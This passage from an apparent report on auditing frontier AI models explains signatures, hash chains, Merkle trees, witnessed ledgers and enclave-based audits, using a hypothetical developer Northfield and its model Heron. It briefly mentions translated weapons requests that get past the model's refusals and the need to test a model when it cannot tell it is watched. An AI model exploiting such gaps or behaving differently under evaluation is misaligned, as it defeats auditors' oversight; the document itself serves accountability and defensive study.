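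Short and colleagues found that teams with a returning member recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, which supports some rotation of inspectors. The effect is small and concerns individual inspectors, so an audit firm could replace the team members who know Northfield best and keep its knowledge of the company. If Northfield chooses the replacement firm, compulsory rotation of firms gives it a regular opportunity to shop for a lenient one.

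### When every auditor misses the same thing

Holznagel thinks some disagreement between auditors is useful. He compares it to lower courts reading a new law differently before a consensus forms. If a standard settles the question too early, every auditor will repeat any mistake in it. The DSA audits already provide an example. EY and KPMG followed common guidance, so both left gaps where the Commission suspected a breach, while FTI, a firm outside the group, gave a judgement on X.

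Auditors of AI models also disagree about method. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it can't tell it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling people's interactions with a model doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both have a point, and if a standard required only one method, every auditor would miss what the other method could find.

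If all five auditors use one method and make identical mistakes, Northfield gains nothing by shopping among them, and its chance of a wrongful pass stays at 20 per cent instead of rising to 67. If a regulator instead commissions all five audits and reads every report, five independent auditors would all miss the deficiency about three times in 10,000, while five identical ones would still miss it one time in five. Real auditors fall between these two cases, because separate teams tend to make some of the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed together more often than expected, and AI auditors have a similar problem.

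Variety is therefore most useful when someone other than the developer chooses the auditors and sees all the results. While developers choose, the case for common definitions, pass marks and report formats is much stronger. Auditors can share these without running identical tests. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that still lets auditors pick their methods. An auditor of Heron could run a common set of 5,000 requests, so that readers can compare its result with other firms' results, and then spend the remaining weeks on its own attacks, which Northfield has never seen.

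## What a signature on an audit establishes

The lead auditor signs the report on Heron, whatever methods the auditors choose. "Signature" can mean two things here. With a personal signature, a named person accepts responsibility for a statement. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act require this of a lead auditor. A digital signature is a number, computed from a file and a secret key, which shows that someone with that key approved exactly that file.

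A signature can show that someone accepts responsibility for an audit report or that the report hasn't changed since it was signed, but one doesn't imply the other. A lead auditor who signs on paper accepts responsibility, but readers can't tell from the signature whether someone later replaced a page. An audit firm's server can digitally sign every file it sends out, which lets readers detect later changes even if no individual has taken responsibility for the contents.

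### Hashes, keys and certificates

A digital signature starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit in a thousand-page report produces a completely different hash. Finding two different files with the same hash is so hard that matching hashes are strong evidence that the files are identical.

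The signer also has a pair of keys, which are very large numbers linked by mathematics. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Working out the private key from the public one would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. Signing and checking a report then takes four steps:

1. The signer's software computes the hash of the report.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
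3. The reader's software computes the hash of the report that arrived.
4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. The signature fits only if the report is unchanged and the signer used the matching private key.

This test doesn't show whose key it was. An impostor could create a pair of keys and publish the public one under the lead auditor's name. Certificates address this problem. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or firm until a given date, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities. The reader has to trust the authority to have checked properly.

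The date of a signature also needs outside confirmation, because a signer can set a computer's clock to any day. To get a trusted timestamp, the signer sends the report's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the hash and time together. The service never sees the report, but its signature shows that the report existed by that time.

Revocation cancels a certificate before it expires, for instance because a thief has copied the private key or the auditor has left the firm. The authority publishes the cancellation, and the reader's software should check for it before accepting a signature. Audit reports often outlast the auditors' certificates, so readers may also need old public keys, and timestamps showing that the auditor signed while the certificate was valid.

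### A signature chain for one finding

Suppose a tester sends the model Heron 1,000 weapons requests in a less common language, and it answers 140. Four people sign records about this finding, starting with the tester, and each later record includes the hash of the signed record before it.

| Record | Signer | Hash included | What the signer states | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
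| Result (R) | Tester | Requests and transcripts | Heron answered 140 of 1,000 requests | Whether the tester scored the answers correctly or left out other tests |
| Analysis (A) | Subcontractor | H(R) | The refusal rate of 86 per cent is below the required 99 | Whether the translated requests were a fair test |
| Opinion (O) | Lead auditor | H(A) | Northfield's claim fails for translated requests | Whether the lead auditor read the analysis |
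| Response (C) | Northfield's safety officer | H(O) | Northfield has added a filter for translated requests | Whether the filter exists or works |

Here H(R) means the hash of the tester's record, including the signature on it, and likewise for the others.

Suppose someone wants to change the record from 140 dangerous answers to 14. Editing the number invalidates the tester's signature. The tester could sign the new number, but the hash of the new result wouldn't match the one in the subcontractor's analysis. The subcontractor would have to sign a new analysis, which would change H(A), so the lead auditor would have to sign again, and then the safety officer. Changing one old number therefore takes the cooperation, or the keys, of all four. If all four cooperate, the new chain is valid, and readers can detect the change only if an outsider has kept one of the old hashes. Keeping those hashes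 is one purpose of the ledgers in the next section.

The chain establishes which keys signed the records, in what order, and that nobody has altered the records since. The order doesn't depend on anybody's clock, because nobody can include the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet. The subcontractor must therefore have signed the analysis after the tester signed the result.

A signature does not establish that a finding is true. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft technical standard that expired in October 2026, proposed signed and chained records of what AI agents do. It defines such evidence as showing what somebody recorded and that the record is unaltered, and expressly excludes whether the recorded action was correct. The same limit applies to the audit of Heron. If the tester counted polite evasions as refusals, the finding would be wrong even with four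 valid signatures. The tester may also have only Northfield's word for which version of Heron answered.

The chain also doesn't show that the evidence is complete. The tester could have run the requests three times and signed only one run. Emirdag's draft numbers its records consecutively, so a missing record leaves a gap, but the numbering can't reveal a test that nobody recorded. It would be better for the lead auditor to sign the test plan before testing starts and include its hash in the chain. Readers could then see that the plan called for three runs and the chain contains one.

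A signature alone does not show whether the tester is competent. An accreditation body could help by issuing certificates only to auditors it has approved and revoking them when it withdraws approval. A valid signature would then show that the body had considered the signer qualified, though the value of that judgment depends on the body's standards.

Redaction complicates checking a signature because deleting a paragraph changes the hash. Emirdag proposes that the signer first remove the sensitive field, replace it with its hash, and then sign. A regulator who later obtained the original field could confirm that it matched. But if the missing field was the number of dangerous answers out of 1,000, anyone could find it by hashing all 1,001 possibilities, which would take well under a second. Adding a long random number to the field before hashing it prevents this.

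### How the chain can fail

A thief who copies the tester's private key can sign false results that pass every check. Suppose this happens on 1 March and the tester notices on 20 March. The thief can't quietly alter a finished finding, because three other people's signatures depend on it. But the thief can send the subcontractor a new false result, which the subcontractor will analyse in good faith. Once the authority revokes the certificate, readers can still trust results with trusted timestamps from before 1 March, if someone can establish when the theft happened. Everything from the following 19 days is in doubt, including the tester's honest work. A signatory who regrets an opinion can also falsely claim that a thief signed it.

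Emirdag's draft requires signers to keep private keys in tamper-resistant hardware and to replace the keys at least once a year. Such hardware makes a key very hard to copy, but it protects less against an intruder who takes over the tester's computer and has the hardware sign a false result.

A signer can backdate a document using their own key. Suppose the lead auditor issues the opinion on 1 April, somebody uses translated requests to get dangerous help from Heron in May, and in June the safety officer signs a response dated 5 April that describes a new filter. The signature is valid. The response includes the hash of the opinion, so the officer couldn't plausibly have dated it in March, but the chain is consistent with any date after 1 April. Only a timestamp or some later record can set the latest possible date, so readers should treat a response without a timestamp as no older than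 the first outside evidence of it.

Emirdag proposes that an independent custodian reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its stated time of capture. This would stop the officer from submitting a record in June and claiming it was captured in April. But the draft's timing rule requires only that the action came no later than the capture. The officer could therefore capture a record of a filter in June and submit it on time, even if Northfield falsely claims to have installed the filter in April.

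The lead auditor may also sign without having seen the evidence. Software computes H(A) in a fraction of a second, and the lead auditor could copy it from an email without opening the analysis. Emirdag's verification steps deliberately work without access to the contents of earlier records. This protects confidential material, but it also means a valid chain can include people who have read nothing. Lead auditors in finance routinely sign for work that others did. Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson note in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that partners delegate most of an audit to middle managers.

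The chain is still useful here, because the lead auditor can't later claim to have approved a different analysis. A signed review note would add more if it listed which transcripts the lead auditor reread, how they would have scored them, and what they asked the subcontractor. A lazy lead auditor could invent all this, but only by writing several specific lies that the subcontractor could contradict.

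A nominal lead auditor, who has no conflicts of interest but signs whatever a conflicted subcontractor writes, is harder to catch. If the subcontractor signs its own analysis, readers can at least see that it took part, but if the lead auditor signs everything, the signatures contain no evidence of the subcontractor's involvement.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, found that the firm signing the report often did only part of the work, especially for companies operating in several countries. It also found that some auditors had given significant roles to firms without the necessary expertise. Since 2017, the signing firm has had to file a form that names every other accounting firm responsible for at least 5 per cent of the audit's hours and gives each firm's share.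 For smaller contributors, the form gives only their number and combined share.

An AI audit could include the same disclosure, although hours are only a rough guide to influence when one specialist's two-day test decides the finding. Somebody would also have to check the forms. In March 2025, the PCAOB (2025) still attributed many of the deficiencies its inspectors found to these forms. Banning subcontracting would go too far, because few firms have every skill that a frontier audit needs. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontractors and consortia for that reason.

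### Whether naming the auditor improves the audit

The best evidence on personal signatures comes from financial auditing. Supporters of naming the partner who leads an audit expected that partners would be more careful if outsiders could blame them, and that investors would be able to compare partners' records. The large audit firms replied that their partners already had enough to fear from their employers, regulators and the courts.

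British law has required the lead audit partner to sign the audit report in their own name for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change, using abnormal accruals among other measures. Accruals are the parts of a company's profit that don't match cash paid or received in the period, and many depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Unusually large accruals can suggest that managers manipulated the figures and the auditor allowed it.

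In the first year of the rule, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. High abnormal accruals and meeting such a threshold are both possible signs of manipulated figures. Auditors attached reservations to their reports more often and charged higher fees. Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally suggested better audits.

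However, a new criminal offence took effect for the same accounting periods as the signature rule, according to *Audit-related provisions*, a briefing from ICAEW, a British accountants' professional body. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 507* (2006), an auditor who knowingly or recklessly causes an audit report to include something materially misleading commits the offence and can be fined without limit. From the same date, auditors could agree with shareholders to cap what they would owe in a lawsuit. Comparisons with foreign companies can't separate the signature's effect from that of the offence or the caps, because all three were British changes, so the improvement may have come from the signature or from the threat of prosecution.

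The Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing audit reports, also made them sign. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality. Their statistical tests suggested that they would have detected an economically important effect if there had been one.

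The American rule is a weaker test of what signatures do, because only the firm signs the audit report. In 2009, the PCAOB raised the idea of making partners sign too. After six years of objections, it instead required firms to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the report first appears in a regulatory filing.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues studied the first year of this rule in *What's in a Name?* (2019). Chan Li also co-wrote the British study. Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts were both lower than in the previous year. But the changes were similar at companies that had already revealed the partner's name at shareholder meetings and at companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule began. Against these comparison groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. On the ninth, companies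 under the new rule recognised bad news in their profits sooner.

Fees rose about 4 per cent relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other group. Relative to the first group, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 0.019 in abnormal accruals to a rise of 0.014. The British study had estimated a fall of 0.041, so any American improvement on this measure was probably less than half as large.

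Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached a more favourable result, finding higher audit quality, higher fees and faster audits in the rule's first year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an early version of that study compared companies only with their own past, so it could have mistaken a general trend for an effect of the rule. Their own study deserves more weight because it had comparison groups, though it too covered only one year.

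Naming auditors can also make them more cautious without making them more accurate. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors warned more often that a company might not survive after the American rule took effect. More of these warnings were false alarms. Such a warning can hasten a bankruptcy, because banks may refuse to lend. If the lead auditor of Heron reacted the same way, Northfield might fail the audit on safeguards that were sound.

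The benefits to investors may take longer to appear. Early research found no significant market reaction when firms filed the forms. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson later studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. After a correction, shares in the same audit partner's other clients returned 0.86 percentage points less than those of other companies affected by the news, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Investors evidently used the partners' names once a mistake had come to light. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, so he has some connection to the rule.

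Lead auditors of AI developers would build a comparable record slowly, because there are few frontier developers to audit and AI has no equivalent of corrected accounts, which show publicly that an earlier favourable opinion was wrong. A public list of signatories would be more useful if it also recorded which of their opinions later proved wrong.

### Liability

American audit firms feared that naming partners in the audit report would expose them to more lawsuits, and the PCAOB moved the names to a separate form mainly for that reason. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member who wanted partners to sign the report, thought the fear was misplaced. In *Statement on Adoption of Rules to Require Disclosure of Engagement Partner* (2015), he quoted an investment director at the pension fund CalPERS, who said that liability comes from a bad audit rather than from a signature. He also cited the law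 professor James Cox, who argued that signing makes no difference to who is liable in state courts. Harris added that plaintiffs mostly don't sue individual partners, because partners can't pay large judgments.

If Harris was right, a signature has to work through conscience and reputation, as he hoped it would. Under the section of British law headed *Senior statutory auditor*, a partner who signs takes on no civil liability that they wouldn't otherwise have had. British audits still seem to have improved, but the criminal offence began at the same time, so the improvement isn't good evidence for the effect of the signature itself.

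The Dutch result counts against the idea that signing alone changes behaviour. The American result is ambiguous because Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. Partners may already have felt accountable enough, or the separate form may have been too weak, because it exposed them to less legal risk than a signed report and didn't require them to sign. The researchers found lower abnormal accruals after the rule among companies at higher risk of being sued, but this pattern didn't hold across their other measures. On balance, the studies suggest that consequences matter more than signatures, but none varied one while holding the other fixed.

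Some consequences for audit partners come from inside the audit firm. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners* covers a period before partners' names were public. After a company corrected its accounts, partner changes followed at that company and at the partner's other clients, who may not have known about the mistake. If large firms were already disciplining partners this way, there was less for public naming to improve.

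Most AI auditing firms are young, and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects their work. A personal signature could therefore do more good than it did in American finance, because there is more carelessness left to prevent. It could also do less, because a careless signatory has little to fear. The FRONTIER Act illustrates the second possibility, since it would require lead partners at licensed assessors to certify their reports but would protect those assessors from most lawsuits.

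Digital signatures could make personal responsibility easier to enforce. To show that a lead auditor was reckless, a prosecutor or regulator has to establish what the auditor approved and when. From a timestamped chain, they could determine whether the analysis reporting 140 dangerous answers was part of the opinion, and a signed review note would help show whether the lead auditor had read it.

Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would probably add to the false alarms that Abbott and colleagues found, since an auditor who is punished severely for missing a fault but not for reporting a false one has a strong incentive to attach reservations. The British offence avoids some of this problem by covering only knowing or reckless falsehoods. Even so, ICAEW worried that audit quality could suffer if auditors believed the law made ordinary negligence a crime, and it asked for guidance instructing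 prosecutors not to prosecute honest mistakes.

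## How a tamper-evident evidence ledger works

An evidence ledger is an ordered, append-only record of the evidence behind an audit. If anyone changes an old record, a reader can find the mismatch. Outsiders routinely keep the ledger's hashes, so even if the four people who signed the records about Heron worked together, they couldn't rewrite those records unnoticed.

A tamper-evident ledger reveals tampering but does not prevent it. Someone who controls the disk can still delete the whole file, and readers would then know only that it was missing.

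For the audit of Heron, the ledger might hold eight records.

| No. | Record | Signer | Why a later reader might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model version: a hash of the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of Heron 4.2 | Northfield | To check that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested |
| 2 | Test configuration: 5,000 direct requests, the filter settings and a pass mark of 99 per cent | Lead auditor | To see whether anybody moved the pass mark |
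| 3 | Access refusal: Northfield would not supply a copy without trained refusals | Lead auditor | To know what the auditor could not test |
| 4 | Raw results: Heron refused 4,970 of 5,000 direct requests | Tester | To score the answers again |
| 5 | Change of scope: the auditor adds 1,000 translated requests | Lead auditor | To see when and why the audit grew |
| 6 | Raw results: Heron answered 140 of the 1,000 translated requests | Tester | To score the answers again |
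| 7 | Draft opinion | Lead auditor | To compare it with the final version |
| 8 | Final opinion | Lead auditor | To rely on it |

Drafts and records of access refusals and scope changes are the documents most likely to go missing from an ordinary project folder. A dated record of a refusal helps the auditor defend any adverse inference drawn from it. A regulator can compare the draft opinion with the published one to see whether the wording was softened.

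The ledger can hold a hash of each file, which is enough to confirm later that the file is genuine. The files themselves, including transcripts that may contain working instructions for weapons, can stay in secure storage. Somebody must preserve them there, because a lost file can't be recovered from its hash.

### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident ledger is a hash chain. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the usual construction. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the records, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then

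t₀ = a string of zeros

tⱼ = H(tⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

The ledger's software hashes the zeros together with record 1 to get t₁, then hashes t₁ together with record 2 to get t₂, and continues up to t₈. This last value, the tip of the chain, depends on all eight records and their order. If somebody edits the access refusal in record 3, t₃ and every later value change. Deleting a record or swapping two also changes the tip. A hospital group that has written down the original t₈ can therefore detect any of these changes by recomputing the chain. Kao proves that anyone who found two different sequences with the same tip would also have found two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for a sound hash function.

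In the signature chain described in the last section, each signer included the hash of the previous record. In a ledger, the operator's software links the records, so people who have never seen one another's work can add to the same sequence.

Kao also makes every ledger entry the same size, because the length of an entry can reveal its contents. If routine results take up one line and access disputes take up six pages, an outsider could count the disputes from the lengths alone.

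Hash chains have two drawbacks. The software must finish each entry before it can finish the next, as Emirdag acknowledges in the draft standard for AI agents' records. This hardly matters for eight records, but it would slow down a laboratory that runs thousands of tests in parallel. Checking an old record also requires every record after it. To confirm that record 6 belongs to the chain, an insurer needs t₅, record 6 and both later records. To check an early record in a chain of a million, the insurer would need nearly all the others.

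### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes that check much shorter by hashing the records in pairs. Write h₁ to h₈ for the hashes of the eight records. The software combines them in three rounds:

- **Pairs:** h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
- **Fours:** h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈).
- **Root:** R₈ = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈).

The root plays the same part as the tip of a chain, since a change to any record changes it. Suppose the insurer has the root from a source it trusts and wants to confirm that record 6, with its 140 dangerous answers, is in the ledger. The operator sends record 6 and three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The insurer's software then does the following:

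1. It hashes record 6 to get h₆.
2. It combines h₅ with h₆ to get h₅₆.
3. It combines h₅₆ with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈.
4. It combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with R₈.

If the two match, record 6 is in the ledger. This is called an inclusion proof. If the operator had sent a version of record 6 that reported only 14 dangerous answers, h₆ would be different, and the operator could not find three other hashes that led to the same root.

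The proof contains three hashes because the tree combines hashes in three rounds, and the insurer needs one missing partner hash for each round. Doubling the number of records adds one round and therefore one hash. Starting from one record, twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes. With SHA-256 that is 640 bytes, about as much as 100 words of plain text.

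### Consistency proofs and witnesses

An inclusion proof ties a record to one root, but it doesn't show that today's ledger continues last month's. The operator could rebuild the tree without the record of the access refusal and publish a new root, and every inclusion proof against the new root would still work.

A consistency proof detects this. Suppose the hospital group saved the root when the ledger had six records. That root was R₆ = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆). The ledger now has eight records, and the operator sends the hospital h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The hospital's software checks two equations:

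H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆) = R₆

H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)) = R₈

The same h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆ appear in both equations, so the first six records must be the same in both ledgers. If the operator had altered record 3, h₁₂₃₄ would have changed, and no single value could satisfy both equations. These proofs stay short even for large ledgers.

The protection goes back only as far as the oldest root an outsider has kept. If the hospital group saved its first root after record 6, the operator could have rewritten records 1 to 6 before then. The operator can also still rewrite anything added since the last saved root. Outsiders therefore need to save roots early and often. A witness is an outside party that keeps or countersigns each new root. Before signing, a careful witness asks for a consistency proof between the last root it signed and the new one, and refuses to sign if the proof fails.

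Without witnesses, the operator can also show different histories to different readers. Suppose Northfield persuades the operator to keep two ledgers that are identical except that one omits the access refusal. The operator shows the full ledger to the regulator and the shortened one to the hospital group. Both readers keep receiving valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each ledger's tree is internally consistent. They can discover the deception only by comparing roots.

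Engineers call this attack equivocation, but not everyone uses the word the same way. Kao uses "non-equivocation" to mean that two different sequences can't share a tip. Readers can therefore compare histories reliably by comparing tips, but an operator can still give two readers different sequences with different tips, so someone has to make that comparison to detect the attack.

Witnesses can check on every reader's behalf that the operator shows everyone the same history. With three witnesses and a rule that readers accept a root only if two have countersigned it, the operator needs four signatures to support two histories, so at least one witness must sign both. In general, with n witnesses and q required signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both histories, through cheating or carelessness. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three must do so. The stricter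 rule makes the ledger less reliable, because it stops working when two witnesses are offline. A witness who signs both histories leaves two contradictory signed roots as evidence.

For Heron, the witnesses could be a regulator, an insurer and a university. They should have different interests, so that Northfield would find it hard to win over two of them. Each witness sees only hashes, so the work takes little effort and involves no confidential material, and a countersignature is not an endorsement of what the records contain.

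### Certificate Transparency

The best working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A browser trusts a certificate if an authority it recognises has signed it, so one bad authority can help someone impersonate any site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that attack led to the creation of the logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs some of them.

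The logs make it likely that somebody will discover a false certificate, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that the authority submitted it to at least two logs. A bank can watch the logs for certificates issued for its web address and report any it didn't request.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, lists letting anyone check the log operators among the system's purposes. A browser usually accepts a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to include the certificate in the log, so that users don't have to wait for a full proof. An earlier IETF draft of the same title (2021) explains that anyone who has seen the timestamp can demand an inclusion proof later. If the operator can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

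A case in 2025 showed how much the system depends on people checking the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up websites, without Cloudflare's authorisation. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice until strangers pointed them out in September 2025. By then one had been valid for more than three months. Cloudflare staff also misjudged the first two private reports and acted on a third, sent to a public mailing list.

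Cloudflare, which runs logs and sells monitoring to others, wrote, "We failed three times." Its monitoring software did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filters were too crude for the number of certificates it manages, and because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own addresses.

Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it couldn't confirm that the keys were gone. The discovery was also partly luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require logged certificates, but most programs that look up web addresses don't, so unlogged ones would still have worked in any such program that trusted Fina.

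An audit ledger would need someone to reject unlogged opinions, as browsers reject unlogged website certificates. Northfield would have to use a witnessed ledger if the hospital group, insurers and regulators all refused opinions that weren't in one. If they accepted a PDF by email instead, Northfield and its auditor could choose what to record.

Monitoring the ledger would be harder than monitoring certificates. A bank recognises a false certificate immediately because it knows it didn't request it, but nobody can tell from a ledger entry that a tester miscounted Heron's refusals. Northfield has the most reason to watch records about Heron, but it would complain only about unfair criticism, so a regulator or a paid monitor would have to look for undeserved praise.

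### SCITT, a general design for signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind in a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* and treat Certificate Transparency as a special case of it. They wrote the design for software supply chains but say it applies to others, and they list audit reports among the statements people may want to register.

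Registering the final opinion on Heron would work like this:

1. The lead auditor signs the opinion, or a hash of it if the text is confidential, and sends it to a transparency service, which operates the ledger.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy might, for instance, admit opinions only from accredited auditors.
3. The service adds the signed statement to the ledger.
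4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

Readers can check the receipt without contacting the service. Birkholz and colleagues' sample receipt is for a ledger of eight records and contains three hashes, like the proof for record 6 above. The service must add a statement to the ledger before releasing its receipt, which is stricter than Certificate Transparency, where a log can promise to add it later. The service must also record its registration policy in the ledger, so that readers can check which rules applied when a statement was registered. An auditor who doesn't trust one service can register the same opinion with several.

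A dishonest service could leave out Heron's access refusal or show different histories to different readers, but it couldn't invent a test result, because it doesn't have the private key the tester uses to sign results.

Three of the design's limits matter for audits. The ledger may not list records in the order people signed them, so a lead auditor could sign a draft in May and register it in July, after seeing how Northfield reacted. Linking the records, as in a signature chain, or setting a deadline for registration would help. Errors also stay in the ledger. The signer corrects one by registering a newer statement on the same subject, so a reader who finds a record needs to check whether a later one replaces it. Finally, if someone steals the service's own key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll the ledger back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. That may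 be the least bad response, but honest auditors would have to register their later records again, and only outside copies could show that the operator hadn't used the theft as an excuse to remove records.

The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026, but much of the rest is still in preparation. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed a standard way for programs to communicate with these services, then with the editors, and a receipt format due for a decision in December. It also listed 39 related documents, mostly drafts by individuals. More than a dozen concern records of what AI agents do, including a second version of Emirdag's draft, filed on 12 October. One from September covers evaluation criteria fixed before a run, which is what record 2 contains. Anyone can submit such a draft, so the number is evidence of interest in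 the idea but not that the designs work.

### Signed logs and blockchains

A public blockchain is also a chain of hashed records, but it has no single operator. Many computers keep copies and follow a shared procedure to agree on each addition. A signed log has one operator, and witnesses can catch that operator cheating.

A blockchain makes it very hard to rewrite the history or create a second one, whereas witnesses can only detect that this has happened. But it also adds expense and complexity. Kao points out that ledger-based systems often charge unpredictable transaction fees and do much of their work in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. Somebody would have to audit those programs too.

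Detection is probably enough for Heron, because the auditor, Northfield, the regulator and the hospital group all know who the others are, and an operator caught with two histories could lose its business or face a lawsuit. A blockchain is more attractive when the parties can't agree on any operator, as might happen with an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, each government could keep its own copy of every root from an ordinary signed log.

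An operator can also combine the two cheaply by keeping the records in a signed log and periodically posting only the root to a public blockchain, which then acts as one more witness and provides an independent timestamp. The IETF's list includes a draft that uses Bitcoin this way. None of these arrangements makes a record more accurate, since a blockchain preserves a miscounted test result as securely as a correct one.

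### Running the audit in sealed hardware

A ledger protects a record only after someone has added it. If the tester invents a record and adds it immediately, every proof will still pass. One way to reduce this risk is to have a computer that neither side controls run the test and sign the result.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed such a system for a developer that won't hand over its model and an auditor that won't reveal its questions. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a shielded part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The processor can issue a hardware attestation, a signed statement about which code the enclave is running. An audit of Heron would take five steps:

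1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a statement that covers the image and the public key.
2. Northfield and the auditor each check this statement. Northfield then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurement.
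4. The processor signs a statement that ties hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code to one overall score. That statement goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses Heron, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its score.

The last step addresses a problem from earlier in the audit, when the tester had to trust Northfield about which version of Heron was answering. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as Northfield putting the wrong version on its servers.

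Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed the model by storing its parameters less precisely. They then ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| Measure | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary processor, compressed model | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
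|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference versions | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the enclave made little difference to its scores, but compressing it made more. An auditor who ran the multiple-choice test in the enclave would have recorded 51.4 per cent for a model that scores 58.9 per cent uncompressed. The design lets a developer sell the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This could be dangerous when the test is whether a model can explain how to make a weapon, because the compressed copy might be less able to do so than the model on sale.

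The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the cost again, so at the paper's prices the sealed run cost about 48 times as much as the chip. If Heron were as small as Llama and wrote 500 tokens in reply to each of 5,000 requests, the enclave would cost about $145 and the graphics chip $3, which is still little compared with the price of an audit. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because the enclave would take nearly 16 days and the chip under four hours.

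Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. When they wrote, those enclaves couldn't span several chips, so a model too big for one chip would still have needed compression. Frontier models are far larger than Llama-3.1-8B, so the prototype is evidence that the procedure works but not that anyone could yet use it on Heron.

The method has limits that faster hardware won't remove. Everyone has to trust the company that makes or runs the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Northfield and the auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware and let readers choose which maker to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions. Researchers have broken into enclaves before, for instance by interfering with their memory. The enclave also releases only an overall score, so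 a reader who suspects that the scoring code counts polite evasions as refusals can't read the answers to check. The method also doesn't work for interviews with Northfield's engineers, which can't be run inside an enclave.

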